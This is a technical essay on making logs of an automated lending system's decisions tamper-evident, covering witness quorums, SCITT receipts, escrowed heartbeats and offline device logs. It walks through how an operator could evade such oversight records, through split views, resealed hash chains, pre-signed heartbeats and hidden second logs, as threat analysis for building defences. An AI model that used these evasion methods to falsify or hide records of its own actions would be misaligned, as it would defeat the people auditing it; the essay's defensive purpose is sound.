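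If the lender alters record 6,204 at 15:05, it has no valid consistency proof to send at 15:10, and the witness refuses to sign. If the lender sends a second checkpoint for 6,250 records, the witness compares the two roots and refuses if they differ. *tlog witness*, a specification that several public witnesses follow, requires a refusal in both cases. It also requires the witness to update its stored checkpoint when it signs, because otherwise the witness could later sign a conflicting version without detecting the conflict.

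A witness's cosignature shows that entries have been added to the log, but none changed or removed, since that witness last checked it. It does not show that any record is true, because the witness never sees the records. A single cosignature also does not rule out a split view, because the lender may have shown a different version of the log to another witness.

Cosignatures also differ in how well they establish the time. Cosignatures in Valsorda's system include a timestamp from the witness. Under the Agent Record draft, the text a witness signs contains no time, so the date depends on the operator's clock or on evidence of when the witness published. The lender should choose witnesses that also sign the time.

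### First sightings, refusals and changed keys

The current version of the Agent Record draft dates from 12 August 2026 and expires on 13 February 2027. It is an individual submission whose author is listed only as "1F916 Maintainer", after the Unicode number of the robot emoji. It documents a registry the project already runs for more than 600 AI agents, with checkpoints and witness signatures every five minutes. Some of its security refinements came from public discussion among those agents. The draft's rules on witnesses are still worth following, because most of them address faults that outside reviewers demonstrated in the project's software.

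A witness seeing a log for the first time has no earlier checkpoint to compare, so it can confirm only that the operator signed the one submitted. An operator that has just rewritten its log can produce a signed checkpoint too. The lender could create this situation in September by renaming its log or by getting a witness to lose its stored data. Coproduct's *Split-Trust*, a guide to running witnesses, warns that the software's default storage loses its record of every log on restart, so an operator could then present an old checkpoint as a first submission. Maintainer forbids checking software to treat a log as witnessed on the basis of a first sighting. The lender can avoid the problem by registering the log with its witnesses while the log is still empty and has no history to rewrite.

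Under another rule, a refusal counts as evidence against the checkpoint. A refusal record in this format repeats the checkpoint's record count and root and otherwise looks like a cosignature with the signature missing, so software that only counted matching records would count it as support.

How much a refusal proves depends on the reason for it. If the witness holds two checkpoints with the same record count, different roots and valid signatures from the lender, the only innocent explanations are a software fault or a stolen key. A failed proof between checkpoints of different sizes is weaker evidence, because the network or a bug may have garbled it, and the lender can clear itself by producing a valid one. The witness does not sign refusals, so anyone could invent one. Maintainer therefore requires each record to include what a third party needs to verify the operator's signature on the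 disputed checkpoint. *tlog witness* likewise allows witnesses to keep failed requests as possible proof of misconduct.

The last rule covers changes to a witness's key. If readers look up witness keys in a directory, anyone who can edit the directory can replace a witness's key with their own and forge that witness's cosignatures. Maintainer recommends that both the old key and the new one sign the change, and that the registry record it in the log. Earlier cosignatures remain valid under the old key. A witness that has lost its old key can't provide both signatures, so readers should treat it as a new witness.

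### How many witnesses must sign

Suppose readers accept a checkpoint if at least *k* of *n* named witnesses have signed it. For a split view, the lender needs two conflicting checkpoints with *k* signatures each, or 2*k* signatures in total. There are only *n* witnesses, so at least 2*k* − *n* of them must sign both. An honest witness never does that:

```
dishonest witnesses needed for a split view        = 2k − n
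dishonest witnesses needed to rewrite seen history = k
absent witnesses that stop the log                 = n − k + 1
```

If there are seven witnesses and five must sign each version of the log, a split view with two versions requires ten signatures, so at least three witnesses must sign twice. With three dishonest witnesses, the lender could have them sign both versions, then show one version to two of the honest witnesses and the other version to the other two. Two dishonest witnesses would not be enough, because each version would need three honest signatures and there are only five honest witnesses.

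Rewriting old records takes more collusion. If all seven witnesses have seen a checkpoint that covers record 6,204, every honest one will refuse to sign a version that changes that record, so the lender needs five dishonest witnesses. But if two were offline at 15:00 and have seen nothing since, they could honestly sign a rewritten log that still matched the 14:50 checkpoint, and three dishonest witnesses would again be enough. The lender should therefore send every checkpoint to all seven, even though five signatures make it valid.

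If more than two witnesses are absent, the log stops in the sense that the lender can still record decisions but cannot issue a checkpoint that readers will accept. Three hostile witnesses could cause this deliberately. A stricter rule makes fraud harder and stoppages easier, as the figures for seven witnesses show:

| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses for a split view | Dishonest witnesses to rewrite seen history | Absent witnesses that stop the log |
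|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 |

If readers require signatures from half the witnesses or fewer, the lender can show them different versions of the log even when every witness is honest. Under a rule of three out of ten, it could show one version to three witnesses and another version to three others. Valsorda mentions this rule as an option for logs that must almost never stop, provided the operator periodically shows the people who monitor the log's contents cosignatures from at least eight of the ten. Eight and three add up to more than ten, so at least one witness must have signed both what the monitors see and what any other reader sees. The protection is still thin because it depends on that one witness being honest.

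Maintainer states that a rewrite is detectable unless every witness colludes. That holds if the reader asks every witness, but five colluding witnesses can fool a reader who stops at five signatures. The two honest witnesses would still hold the old checkpoint, so they are worth asking in a serious dispute.

### Shared owners, machines and software

These formulas apply to witnesses that act and fail independently. For example, if each of the seven has a 5 per cent chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least three are dishonest is about 0.4 per cent. If one company owns three of the seven and has the same 5 per cent chance of being dishonest, the chance that a split view is possible rises to about 5 per cent, because the company can supply all three double signatures itself. It can also stop the log by switching its witnesses off.

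Witnesses today normally share an owner. Sigsum is an open-source project for publicly logging signatures, for example on software releases. Rudberg (2026) explains in *Named policies for Sigsum* that the project's first built-in production policy names three witnesses, operated by the companies Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis. All three companies have the same parent. Rudberg acknowledges this weakness and expects later policies to add more independent witnesses.

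Valsorda's keyserver, a demonstration service that publishes people's encryption keys, requires signatures from two of its three witnesses. The witnesses belong to a team at Google, to Mullvad and to Geomys, Valsorda's organisation, which also runs the keyserver. With *n* = 3 and *k* = 2, one dishonest witness is enough for a split view, and the operator already controls one of the three. Geomys could show one version of the log to Google's witness and another to Mullvad's, and sign both with its own. Nothing suggests that it would, but an operator's own witness should never count towards the quorum.

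Shared machines create a similar dependence. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a witness that runs in the same process as some of the organisation's test logs and on the same computer as its production certificate logs. An intruder who took over that computer could reach both the logs and the witness. If the lender's seven witnesses all rented servers from one cloud company, a single outage or rogue administrator there could affect them all.

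Software is harder to diversify. Google's TrustFabric team developed OmniWitness, which other operators also run. If a flaw made it accept a false consistency proof, every honest operator running that version would sign the same forgery. A faulty update that they all installed would have the same effect. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that custodians around the world hold 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small dedicated computers that run the witness software. But it counts them as one "reputational unit" because they all rely on TrustFabric's reputation.

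The lender should therefore count each owner once, however many machines it has. Valsorda's policy format supports this by letting an operator have several witnesses, any one of which can provide that operator's signature. The lender also has to fix the list of witnesses and the number of signatures required before any dispute, or it could later choose whichever five had signed its preferred version. Rudberg's solution is to publish each policy under a name and never change its contents. If better witnesses become available, Sigsum will issue a new policy under a new name.

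### Receipts from an outside log

The lender still keeps the log when witnesses sign it, whereas in the SCITT architecture an outside organisation keeps a log of its own. The IETF published the architecture as RFC 9943 in June 2026, after public review and with community consensus.

SCITT calls the outside organisation a transparency service. The lender signs a statement and sends it to the service. The statement can contain a hash of the payload instead of the payload itself. The service identifies the sender, verifies the signature, applies its published admission rules and adds the statement to an append-only log. It then returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof. Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt without contacting the service or the lender.

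Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that registration proves only that the lender produced the statement, which may be false, and that the lender may register some statements and hold back others. They advise readers to reject any statement that lacks a receipt from a service the readers trust. This stops the lender from producing an unregistered record 6,204 during the dispute, but it does not reveal a decision that the lender never registered or mentioned.

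Two other provisions matter for a log that has to reveal its operator's misconduct. Receipts must support inclusion proofs, but consistency proofs are optional, so a reader may have no compact way to confirm that the service has only added to its log. And if someone steals the service's receipt key, the service is allowed to roll its log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts from there. This is sensible after a real theft, but a dishonest service could falsely claim a theft to justify dropping records. A witness that had cosigned the longer log would refuse to cosign the shorter one, leaving evidence of the rollback.

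In Emirdag's profile, the custodian acts as the transparency service and must have no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. Birkholz and colleagues require SCITT services to keep a single history, but they also assume that a service may be corrupt or compromised. If a service shows readers different histories, auditors with access to it can find the inconsistency and prove it. Emirdag therefore overstates the protection by describing SCITT as a guarantee that two readers cannot see different versions of the same chain.

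Emirdag admits that if the operator and the custodian collude, they can invent, suppress or change records, and readers who rely only on that custodian's receipts will not notice. Emirdag calls this "the fundamental limitation of any two-party evidence system". In the quorum formulas, a single custodian is one witness out of one. A dishonest custodian acting alone can't forge the lender's signature, and anyone with an earlier receipt can expose a rewritten chain. But if the lender cooperates, it can supply the missing signatures, and applicants rarely have receipts.

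The remedy is to add parties. An operator can register the same statement with several SCITT services and attach all their receipts, and a custodian can also have witnesses cosign its log. The lender could cut the number of statements from 10,000 a day to 144 by registering checkpoints instead of decisions. CLL, an IETF (2026) draft, treats a SCITT service that registers checkpoints as one kind of witness. However, SCITT only requires services to check the signature and the signer's identity, so the lender needs a service whose own rules add a consistency check.

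### Witnessing in deployed systems

Certificate Transparency is the oldest large system of this kind, but it works without a quorum of cosigning witnesses. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, requires signed timestamps from two logs with different operators for a website's certificate valid for up to 180 days, and three timestamps for a longer-lived one. A timestamp is the log's promise to include the certificate, and browsers generally accept it without checking that the log did so. Outside monitors have to catch broken promises by downloading and comparing the logs. Transparency.dev's *And that’s a wrap!* (2025), a summary of a conference that October, mentions a talk by one monitor on the log failures they had detected. It also describes a planned redesign, Merkle Tree Certificates, which Valsorda expects to bring the system closer to newer logs with cosigned checkpoints.

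The Go checksum database holds the hash of each version of each software package for Google's programming language, Go. The standard download tool checks an inclusion proof before accepting a package. Google operates the log, so outside checks matter. *Verifying Go Reproducible Builds* is by someone who does not work for Google and has run an auditor called Source Spotter since 2020. Source Spotter's *Checksum Database Auditor* reports that by 15 February 2026 it had verified all 50,138,204 records then in the database. Programmers can also send Source Spotter the latest checkpoint from their own computers, and it reports whether that checkpoint is consistent with the log it has audited. The regulator and the applicant's lawyer would have needed this comparison.

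Outside audits of a log do not protect users whose software checks the proofs incorrectly. In August 2026, Go (2026) announced a fix for a flaw that had let a malicious download server bypass this check, which was undetectable from the log.

Logs outside the certificate system can get cosignatures through the Witness Network, a shared list from which public witnesses automatically take the logs they serve. Valsorda added the keyserver by submitting three lines of text: the log's public key, a contact address and a limit of 1,440 requests a day, which is ten times what the lender would need. This got the keyserver a handful of witnesses, and Valsorda picked three of them.

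Few public witnesses are ready for evidence that may have to stand up in court. In April 2026, Transparency.dev listed Google witnesses for development and staging (trials under near-production conditions). Google ran both kinds on a best-effort basis and was still preparing a production witness. Geomys runs its Navigli witness on the newest development version of its software, expects bugs, and does not page anyone when it fails. The three companies behind Sigsum's policy offer production witnesses, but they share a parent company, so they count as one party in a quorum.

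Cloudflare, an outside internet infrastructure company, has audited the log of WhatsApp's key directory since 2024. The directory lists the encryption keys of WhatsApp's users, and a false entry could let someone read another person's messages. *keytrans* (2025), the minutes of an IETF working group, mentions Cloudflare's auditing software alongside a separate program from the messaging service Signal. Having two independently written programs reduces the risk from shared software faults.

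An auditor does more than a witness. IETF's *Updates in witness ecosystem* (2024) says an auditor validates the structure of a particular kind of log, which can take substantial resources, while a witness gives a more general guarantee and can serve many logs. If an outsider signs before an update takes effect, its outages delay the service, but if it signs afterwards, fraud may go unnoticed for a while. WhatsApp's arrangement depends heavily on Cloudflare. For a user who relies on Cloudflare's signature alone, *n* and *k* are both 1, and one dishonest auditor is enough for a split view.

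### Who witnesses AI logs

Outside witnessing of AI logs has barely begun. The Agent Record registry is running and receives witness signatures every five minutes, but its maintainer does not say who the witnesses are. The draft calls witness independence "the system's security parameter", so without knowing who the witnesses are, a reader cannot judge how much protection their signatures add. AGTP-LOG, a 2026 IETF draft for another kind of agent log, gives each platform its own log by default and leaves witnesses to be defined later.

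Hard Witness, a company that sells audit software for AI systems, proposes that regulators and government AI safety institutes hold the witness keys. An agent program on the operator's servers would sign each event as it happened, the witnesses would sign a periodic summary, and an inspector could check both offline on a laptop. The company offers a trial in which three of five witnesses must sign and the participating institute holds at least one key. It describes the witness software as complete but names no institute that runs it, and it is still asking institutes on its website whether they would find such a system useful.

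The lender could use the public witnesses today, since they accept logs regardless of content. Its checkpoints would reveal how many decisions it makes every ten minutes, which might be useful to competitors, but nothing about the applicants. The witnesses' operators currently pay the costs themselves. Valsorda describes witnesses as cheap enough to run free of charge for the public benefit. In *Certificate Transparency*, IPng Networks offers witnesses "as a courtesy" to developers and promises to support its testing witness until December 2029. Google invites anyone who wants guaranteed service to get in touch.

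The operator of a free witness has no obligation to the lender and may withdraw it, reset it or leave it down over a weekend. Under the five-of-seven rule, the log stops if three witnesses are lost this way. A lender that depends on cosignatures therefore needs contracts with at least five of its witnesses, covering uptime, notice of withdrawal and the preservation of old keys.

Paying witnesses brings back some of the dependence they are meant to remove, because a witness that relies on the lender's fees has a reason to please the lender. The risk is smaller than with an ordinary auditor, because signing is automatic and the witness has no judgement calls to make in the lender's favour. To help the lender cheat, a witness would have to sign something its software had rejected, and the two conflicting signatures could destroy the trust of all its other customers. The lender can reduce the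 risk further by paying the same fee whether or not the witness signs, and by using witnesses for whom it is a minor client.

A regulator would be a good choice for one of the seven, because it needs no fee from the lender and has its own reason to want a trustworthy log. The work would be light. If the regulator supervised 500 lenders of this size, it would receive 72,000 checkpoints a day, which is less than one a second. IPng's free testing witness accepts ten a second.

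## Depositing heartbeats in escrow

A witness needs to keep only the latest checkpoint of each log, so months after the refusal it may no longer have the one from 15:00. It also doesn't have to raise an alarm when a log stops sending updates. An escrow holder keeps every summary where the lender cannot change or withdraw it, and expects the next one at a fixed time.

### The fields of a heartbeat

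A heartbeat is a checkpoint with extra fields that tie it to a schedule and to the heartbeats before it. The lender registers its log with the holder while the log is still empty, and deposits heartbeat 0 at midnight. With one every ten minutes after that, the 15:00 heartbeat is number 90:

| Field | Content at 15:00 | Bytes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log identity | Hash of the log's registration entry | 32 | Stops the lender from substituting another log's heartbeat |
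| Heartbeat number | 90 | 8 | Reveals a lost or deleted heartbeat |
| Record count | 6,250 | 8 | Reveals a shortened log |
| Merkle root | Root over all 6,250 records | 32 | Fixes the records and their order |
| Time | 15:00:00 by the lender's clock | 8 | Gives the moment the summary describes |
| Previous heartbeat | Hash of heartbeat 89 | 32 | Fixes all earlier heartbeats |
| Random value | Value the holder sent at 14:50 | 32 | Shows that the lender signed after 14:50 |
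| Signature | Lender's signature over the other fields | 64 | Stops the lender from disowning the heartbeat |

At these sizes, a heartbeat takes 216 bytes. The lender cannot have signed it before 14:50, when the holder issued the random value, or after the holder received it, as recorded by the holder's clock. The time field is weaker evidence of when the lender signed than either the random value or the holder's clock.

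### What the holder checks and acknowledges

When heartbeat 90 arrives, the holder should:

1. Verify the signature with the public key from the registration.
2. Confirm that the log identity is on its register and that the number is one higher than the last.
3. Compare the previous-heartbeat field with its own hash of heartbeat 89.
4. Confirm that the random value is the one it issued for this heartbeat.
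5. Compare the lender's time with its own clock, allowing a difference of perhaps 30 seconds.
6. Confirm that the record count has not fallen and, if the count is unchanged, that the root is unchanged too.

The holder then stores the heartbeat and returns a signed acknowledgement containing the heartbeat's hash, its arrival time and the random value for heartbeat 91. If a check fails, the holder sends a signed rejection that names the failed check. It should still keep the rejected heartbeat, because a faulty summary with the lender's valid signature may be evidence against the lender.

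These six checks would not catch an edit to an old record. If the lender altered record 3,000 at 14:55, heartbeat 90 would pass, and somebody would find the edit only by comparing the log with heartbeat 89. The lender can fix this by attaching a consistency proof or witnesses' cosignatures to each heartbeat.

The holder needs only the lender's public key, so it can check heartbeats but cannot forge them. In Schneier and Kelsey's keyed scheme, anyone who could check an entry could also forge one. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) separated creating a log from verifying it. John Kelsey, in a message quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), wrote that Holt's use of digital signatures made such logs far more practical. Kelsey added that they work only if the logging machine is honest when it writes the entries, and the same applies to heartbeats.

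### What the 15:00 heartbeat fixes

Suppose the holder's acknowledgement arrives at 15:00:02. Whether an edit to decision 6,204 leaves a trace depends on when the lender makes it:

| Time of the edit | Result |
|---|---|
| 14:56 | The root in heartbeat 90 covers the edited record, so there is no trace |
| 15:00:01, before the heartbeat reaches the holder | The lender can discard the heartbeat and sign a new one, so there is no trace |
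| 15:05 | The edited record does not lead to the root in heartbeat 90 |
| Six months later, with the whole log re-signed | The edited record does not lead to the root in heartbeat 90 |

The exposure window therefore ends when the holder receives the heartbeat, which may be later than the scheduled time. A two-second delay hardly matters, but a broken connection could keep the window open for hours.

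In a dispute, the applicant's lawyer gets heartbeat 90 from the holder and gets record 6,204, with its nine-hash inclusion proof, from the lender. The lender may claim to have lost the record, but it cannot supply a different one that passes the check against the heartbeat.

### Why empty heartbeats matter

According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, CloudTrail, the logging service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), already creates a signed digest every hour. Each digest contains a hash of each log file delivered in that hour and the previous digest's signature. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, CloudTrail sends a digest even after an hour without activity, so the customer can show that there were no log files to deliver.

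Suppose the lender closes its system for maintenance between 02:00 and 03:00. The heartbeats during that hour all have the same record count and root, but each has a new number, time, random value and signature. They commit the lender to having logged nothing in that hour. If the lender later wants to add a decision dated 02:30, it can only add it at the current end of the log.

CloudTrail's digests are not in escrow, because AWS delivers them to the same customer-controlled storage area as the log files. A customer cannot forge AWS's signature but can delete digests. Deleting one from the middle of the chain leaves a visible break. But a customer can also switch the digests off. In AWS's example, a customer disables them from noon on 2 January to noon on 10 January. There are no digests for those eight days, and the next one starts a new chain with no link to the old one. The lender's holder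 should refuse any heartbeat after number 0 that has no predecessor.

In sample output from CloudTrail's checker (AWS, 2026), one of 23 digests fails its signature check, but the summary still reports 63 of 63 log files as valid. The total apparently leaves out files that only the faulty digest listed. AWS says the checker also indicates the period it could not validate, which is more useful than the total. A holder's report should also list the minutes without valid heartbeats, since a high percentage of valid heartbeats could hide a gap in the hour in dispute.

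### halo-record and the deleted Tuesday

Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, describes Brian Kuan's open-source recorder for AI agents, which writes each tool call, model call, data access and approval to a hash chain. Zorz points out that an operator could delete "the embarrassing Tuesday" and reseal the chain, leaving a file with no internal flaw. To guard against this, an outside party periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash.

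In the lender's case, a week's log holds 70,000 records. If the lender deletes the third day's records and recomputes the chain, 60,000 remain. Suppose an outsider has the record count from the end of the third day, 30,000, and the hash at that point. In the recomputed log, record 30,000 is from the end of the fourth day, so its hash differs from the outsider's, and the outsider can detect the change without seeing any records.

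According to the documentation for the *halo-record* package, a chain held only by its operator proves that "nothing was edited or reordered after the fact". This is wrong if the operator is the suspect, because the operator can reseal the chain after an edit just as well as after a deletion. A commenter raised this objection when Kuan, posting as brian_kuan, presented the project to programmers in *Show HN*. Kuan replied that the protection comes from publishing summaries on a schedule, and that a customer would notice a missed one.

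The package provides the summary but not the rest of the escrow arrangement. Its documentation gives a command for depositing a summary but sets no schedule, and the example writes the summary to a local file that the operator could rewrite. The outside party receives only the count and the hash, so it has to keep its own record of arrival times. Kuan plans to fund the project through a hosted witness service, now in early access, and agreed with a commenter that no well-known organisation hosts such a service. Kuan told Zorz that most of the project's adopters are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

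### Depositing the records as well

Hashes cannot restore a lost log. If a fire destroys the lender's storage, the holder has only 216 bytes about the first 6,250 decisions. A lender with something to hide could also destroy the log deliberately, so it is safest to deposit the encrypted records too.

Whoever has the decryption key can read the deposited records. If only the lender has it, the lender can destroy it and make the deposit useless. If the escrow holder has it, the holder can read every applicant's finances. It is better to encrypt the records with a regulator's public key, so that the holder cannot read them and the regulator can read them only after the holder releases them.

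Under this arrangement the holder cannot check what it receives, so the lender could deposit random bytes. The regulator should therefore occasionally decrypt a sample and compare it with the Merkle root in the matching heartbeat. If heartbeats are deposited every ten minutes, the records need depositing only once a day, because the heartbeats already fix what the daily deposit must contain. The lender could still lose up to a day of records, but it could not replace them with different ones.

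### Terms borrowed from domain-name escrow

The domain-name system offers a tested model for such contracts. ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, accredits registrars, the companies that register domain names for customers. Domain Incite's *DENIC kicks out NCC as ICANN's sole escrow agent* reports that ICANN began requiring registrars to deposit their customer data with an outside agent in 2007, after a scandal at the registrar RegisterFly. ICANN wanted to avoid losing domains when a registrar failed, so the deposits contain the data itself.

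ICANN's *Registrar Data Escrow Specifications 2024* (2024) requires the registrar to hash each file, encrypt it with the agent's public key and sign it. The agent then checks the hashes, the signature and each record. One faulty record makes the whole deposit fail. ICANN's *Registrar Data Escrow Agreement* (2017), a template for a contract between a registrar, an agent and ICANN, covers release, audits and termination. Most of these terms suit the lender with some changes:

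| Subject | Registrar escrow | Lender's heartbeats |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Full deposit weekly, with daily additions for large registrars | Heartbeat every ten minutes, encrypted records daily |
| Independence | No shared ownership, management or staff | The same |
| Reporting | Agent reports missing, failed and valid deposits within 24 hours | Holder reports a missed heartbeat within an hour and all results daily |
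| Release | Agent releases data within 24 hours of ICANN's signed request | Holder releases heartbeats to the regulator, a court or a complainant |
| Storage | Two copies, normally for one year | Two copies for as long as anyone can complain |
| Change of agent | 60 days' notice and help with the transfer | The same, with both holders receiving heartbeats during the change |

The rules on release need the largest change. Under the 2017 agreement, every release requires a notice from ICANN, which may act alone or jointly with the registrar. Domain name owners cannot request a release. In a credit dispute, the applicant needs that right because a complaint would otherwise depend on the regulator's willingness to act. Granting it poses little privacy risk because a heartbeat contains no personal data, and the applicant needs only two of them, from 14:50 and 15:00. The encrypted records should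 go only to the regulator or a court. The lender should be told of each release afterwards but not be able to block it.

According to ICANN, a missed deposit can also be grounds for release. The lender's contract could adopt this rule, so that if deposits stop for a prolonged period, the escrow agent automatically sends all earlier heartbeats to the regulator.

ICANN can punish a registrar that stops depositing, but the process is slow. After the agent's report, ICANN can send a formal breach notice, and a registrar that does not fix the problem within 21 days may lose its accreditation. ICANN (2025) lists escrow failures among the reasons for breach notices to four registrars that year. In December, ICANN (2025) sent the registrar Brennercom a notice citing late deposits and unpaid fees. CADE's *ICANN terminates two registrars over compliance and DNS abuse failures* reports that another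 registrar, IPIP, was to lose its accreditation on 13 September 2026. Missing deposits were only one of IPIP's failures too, so these cases do not show that ICANN would end an accreditation over escrow alone.

A lender could miss 3,024 heartbeats in 21 days. Its contract therefore needs consequences that begin within minutes or hours.

### When a heartbeat does not arrive

Suppose heartbeat 90 is due at 15:00, but the holder receives nothing until 15:40. A cable may have failed, or the lender may have used the time to edit its records. *Secure Logging with Crash Tolerance* (Blass and Noubir, 2017) describes the same ambiguity within a single machine. An intruder can delete log entries and then crash the machine, leaving the log as it would look after a power failure. The paper's solution writes each encrypted event to a pseudo-random position in the log file, so the position no longer depends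 on when the event happened. This helps against an intruder but not against the lender, who controls the machine and its keys from the start.

When the connection returns, the lender should send one heartbeat for the current time, still numbered 90, and no backdated ones for the slots it missed. A jump in the numbers then always means a deposit has gone missing, and a gap in arrival times means the lender sent nothing. The new heartbeat covers 6,528 records, including 347 that were not in heartbeat 89. The lender could have edited the oldest of those 347 at any time in the past 50 minutes.

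A grace period prevents false alarms over short faults. If a heartbeat is due at 15:00 and the grace period is two minutes, the holder raises no alarm until 15:02. The grace period only delays the alarm, so the records can still be edited until a heartbeat arrives. It also needs a firm end. When stricter checks of registrars' deposits began in 2022, ICANN allowed time to correct faults, and later extended this "until further notice" (ICANN, 2022). Registrars had complained that the error reports did not show which records were wrong.

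For longer gaps, the contract can include a presumption against the lender. For example, if no heartbeat covers a decision within an hour, the lender may not rely on its own record of that decision without other supporting evidence. The lender then gains little by withholding heartbeats. Because the rule applies whatever caused the gap, an honest lender would sometimes lose a dispute because of a network fault, and an outsider could exploit the rule by blocking the connection. Sending each heartbeat to two holders over separate networks reduces both risks.

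A stricter remedy is to stop making decisions when the acknowledgements stop. The lender could allow three missed heartbeats and then put new applications in a queue, which would grow by about 69 every ten minutes. More strictly still, the lender could withhold each decision from the applicant until the holder has acknowledged a heartbeat that covers it. The applicant would then receive decision 6,204 just after 15:00 instead of at 14:53, and the record would be fixed before they could react to the refusal.

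A delay of up to ten minutes is acceptable for most loans, so the lender should probably adopt this version. It makes lending depend on the holder's service, so the lender should accept an acknowledgement from either of two holders to avoid stoppages. A system that controls a moving vehicle cannot wait for an acknowledgement, and stopping it may be dangerous, so it has to continue and leave a visible gap.

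### Heartbeats signed in advance

Without the random value, the lender could sign a weekend's worth of empty heartbeats on Friday and have a simple program send them on time. The holder would receive an unbroken series even if the recorder was off all weekend. An intruder could do something similar even if the lender keeps its signing key in a hardware module, because an hour's access is not enough to steal the key but may be enough to have the module sign thousands of heartbeats for later use.

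The random value makes such heartbeats useless, because nobody can sign heartbeat 91 before the holder issues its value. GLACIS's *Attestation Service*, the documentation of an AI governance product, describes a related method. Software running beside the AI system calls a "heartbeat" address and receives a token for the current period, which lasts an hour by default. The service rejects records that refer to an expired or future period. An operator could still prepare records up to an hour ahead, whereas the lender's holder issues a new value every ten minutes.

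A fresh value proves only that somebody with access to the key was active during the interval. The lender could disconnect the recorder but leave its signing server running to sign empty heartbeats in real time. The holder cannot detect this because, from outside, it looks the same as a system that made no decisions.

### Several secret logs

Suppose the lender again keeps two logs of the same decisions, one with human reviews and one without, but deposits heartbeats for both under different names. In a dispute, it produces whichever log helps its case and doesn't mention the other.

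This differs from a split view because nobody sees the second log, so readers cannot detect it by comparing what they received. Witnesses do not help either, because each log only grows and a witness will sign both. The holder sees two valid series of hashes and has no reason to suspect that they describe the same decisions.

The remedy is to allow only one registered log per system. The register must exist before the first decision, and heartbeats from any other log should not be accepted as evidence in a dispute. A regulator or industry body should keep a single public register, because if each holder kept its own, the lender could register a different log with each. Every decision letter can then include the log's identity, so the applicant can check it against the register.

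The entry should describe an activity, such as all the lender's consumer credit decisions. If it named only a piece of software, the lender could claim that an inconvenient decision came from another program. When the lender replaces its system, the last heartbeat of the old log should name the new log, and heartbeat 0 of the new log should contain the hash of that last heartbeat. AWS CloudTrail does part of this by sending a final digest when a customer stops logging.

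### A holder that fails, colludes or ignores alarms

Holders go out of business, sell their escrow service or lose interest in it. ICANN's main agent was originally Iron Mountain, whose escrow business NCC Group later bought. ICANN's *Registrar Data Escrow Program* names DENIC as the only agent that ICANN itself has designated since July 2023, and says that NCC Group was to stop providing the service in November 2024. The change itself caused failures. *Decades-old US registrar gets a spanking* (Murphy, 2025) reports that ICANN sent the registrar Netdorm a breach notice partly because it had apparently not completed the move to DENIC.

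Because the heartbeats form a hash chain, a new holder that trusts its copy of the latest heartbeat can detect any missing or altered earlier one after a transfer. The lender should also keep the old holder's signed acknowledgements because, even after that holder closes, they prove when the heartbeats arrived.

A dishonest holder could let the lender replace heartbeat 90, but the two would also have to replace every later heartbeat and sign new acknowledgements. A copy of any original heartbeat they replaced, kept elsewhere, would expose them. The lender should therefore use two holders with different owners, and each holder should regularly send its latest heartbeat to the other. A dishonest holder could also help the lender cheat by revealing its random values in advance. If each heartbeat has to contain random values from both holders, one dishonest holder is not enough.

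Ignored alarms are probably a more common danger than fraud, because the lender is the holder's customer and the holder has little reason to report it. ICANN requires the escrow agent to report valid deposits as well as missing and failed ones, so ICANN can notice when the reports stop. The lender's holder should likewise send the regulator a daily report on all 144 expected heartbeats. The regulator can also test the holder by having the lender skip a heartbeat at an agreed time and checking that the holder raises the alarm.

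### Devices that cannot reach an outside party

PALA-1, the record format by Sparysh and Verteletskyi, is for devices that cannot contact a holder. Some work where there is no network, and others belong to organisations that forbid outside connections. Many also lack the computing power or battery life to sign every record. Such a device can't halt when an acknowledgement fails to arrive, and under PALA-1 logging never holds up the device's work.

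As a result, a busy device sometimes has to drop records. According to the draft, a log with silent omissions is "worse than no log". PALA-1 requires the device to write a record, called SHED, that gives the class and number of the dropped records and the length of time involved. The sample log in the draft contains one for 400 records dropped over 12 seconds. The device may never drop a SHED record.

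A SHED record shows how much data is missing but not what that data contained. An operator could drop 400 awkward records and blame a heavy load. An investigator can check this excuse against the remaining records, since a device that was nearly idle just before and after the gap had no obvious reason to drop anything.

The device also keeps its latest hash in a separate local store, such as the operating system's protected storage for passwords. After a crash, the log may extend a few records beyond the stored hash, and PALA-1 reports this as a tail that the store does not cover. If the stored hash matches no record in the log, somebody has replaced or shortened the log. An owner who controls both the log and the store can still rewrite them together.

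The owner can also discard the log, start again from the first record and present the device as new. Sparysh and Verteletskyi call this a "fresh genesis". A security chip that signs the log does not prevent it, because the chip will sign the new log too. A hardware counter that can never return to zero is more effective, because a new log on a used device would begin with the counter already advanced. The owner could still switch to another device.

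PALA-1 lets a device prove when its log existed by making a deposit with an outside holder when it is next in contact. The device then writes a record that names the range of records the deposit covers. Later records stay unproven until the next deposit. Suppose an inspection robot spends six days in a flooded mine and makes a deposit on its return. Its owner can't change the deposited log undetected after that, but could have rewritten any part of it before then. If the holder supplies a random value before departure and the robot writes it into its first record, the deposit also shows that the owner did not prepare the log before the trip.

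Sparysh and Verteletskyi have so far tested this deposit method only by registering a log's latest hash with a SCITT emulator on their own computer, not yet with a service run by an unrelated party. Where policy forbids any outside connection, this method cannot be used. The remaining option is for an inspector with access to the site to copy down the latest hash on each visit and keep it where the owner cannot reach it.

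## Choosing how often to deposit, with whom, and at what cost

A shorter interval between heartbeats leaves the lender less time to alter a record but requires more deposits. Some holders charge for each deposit, and some take so long to confirm one that a shorter interval hardly helps.

### How long a record stays open to changes

Let *T* be the interval between heartbeats and *d* the deposit delay, the time between a heartbeat falling due and an outsider holding it. A decision made just after a heartbeat waits *T* for the next one and then *d* for that one to arrive. A decision made just before a heartbeat waits only *d*. If decisions come at a steady rate *r*:

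```
longest exposure window              = T + d
average exposure window              = T/2 + d
most records open to change at once  = r(T + d)
```

The lender makes 10,000 decisions a day, and the holder's acknowledgement takes two seconds:

| Interval | Longest window | Average window | Most records open at once | Deposits a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 min 2 s | 32 s | about 7 | 525,600 |
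| 10 minutes | 10 min 2 s | 5 min 2 s | about 70 | 52,560 |
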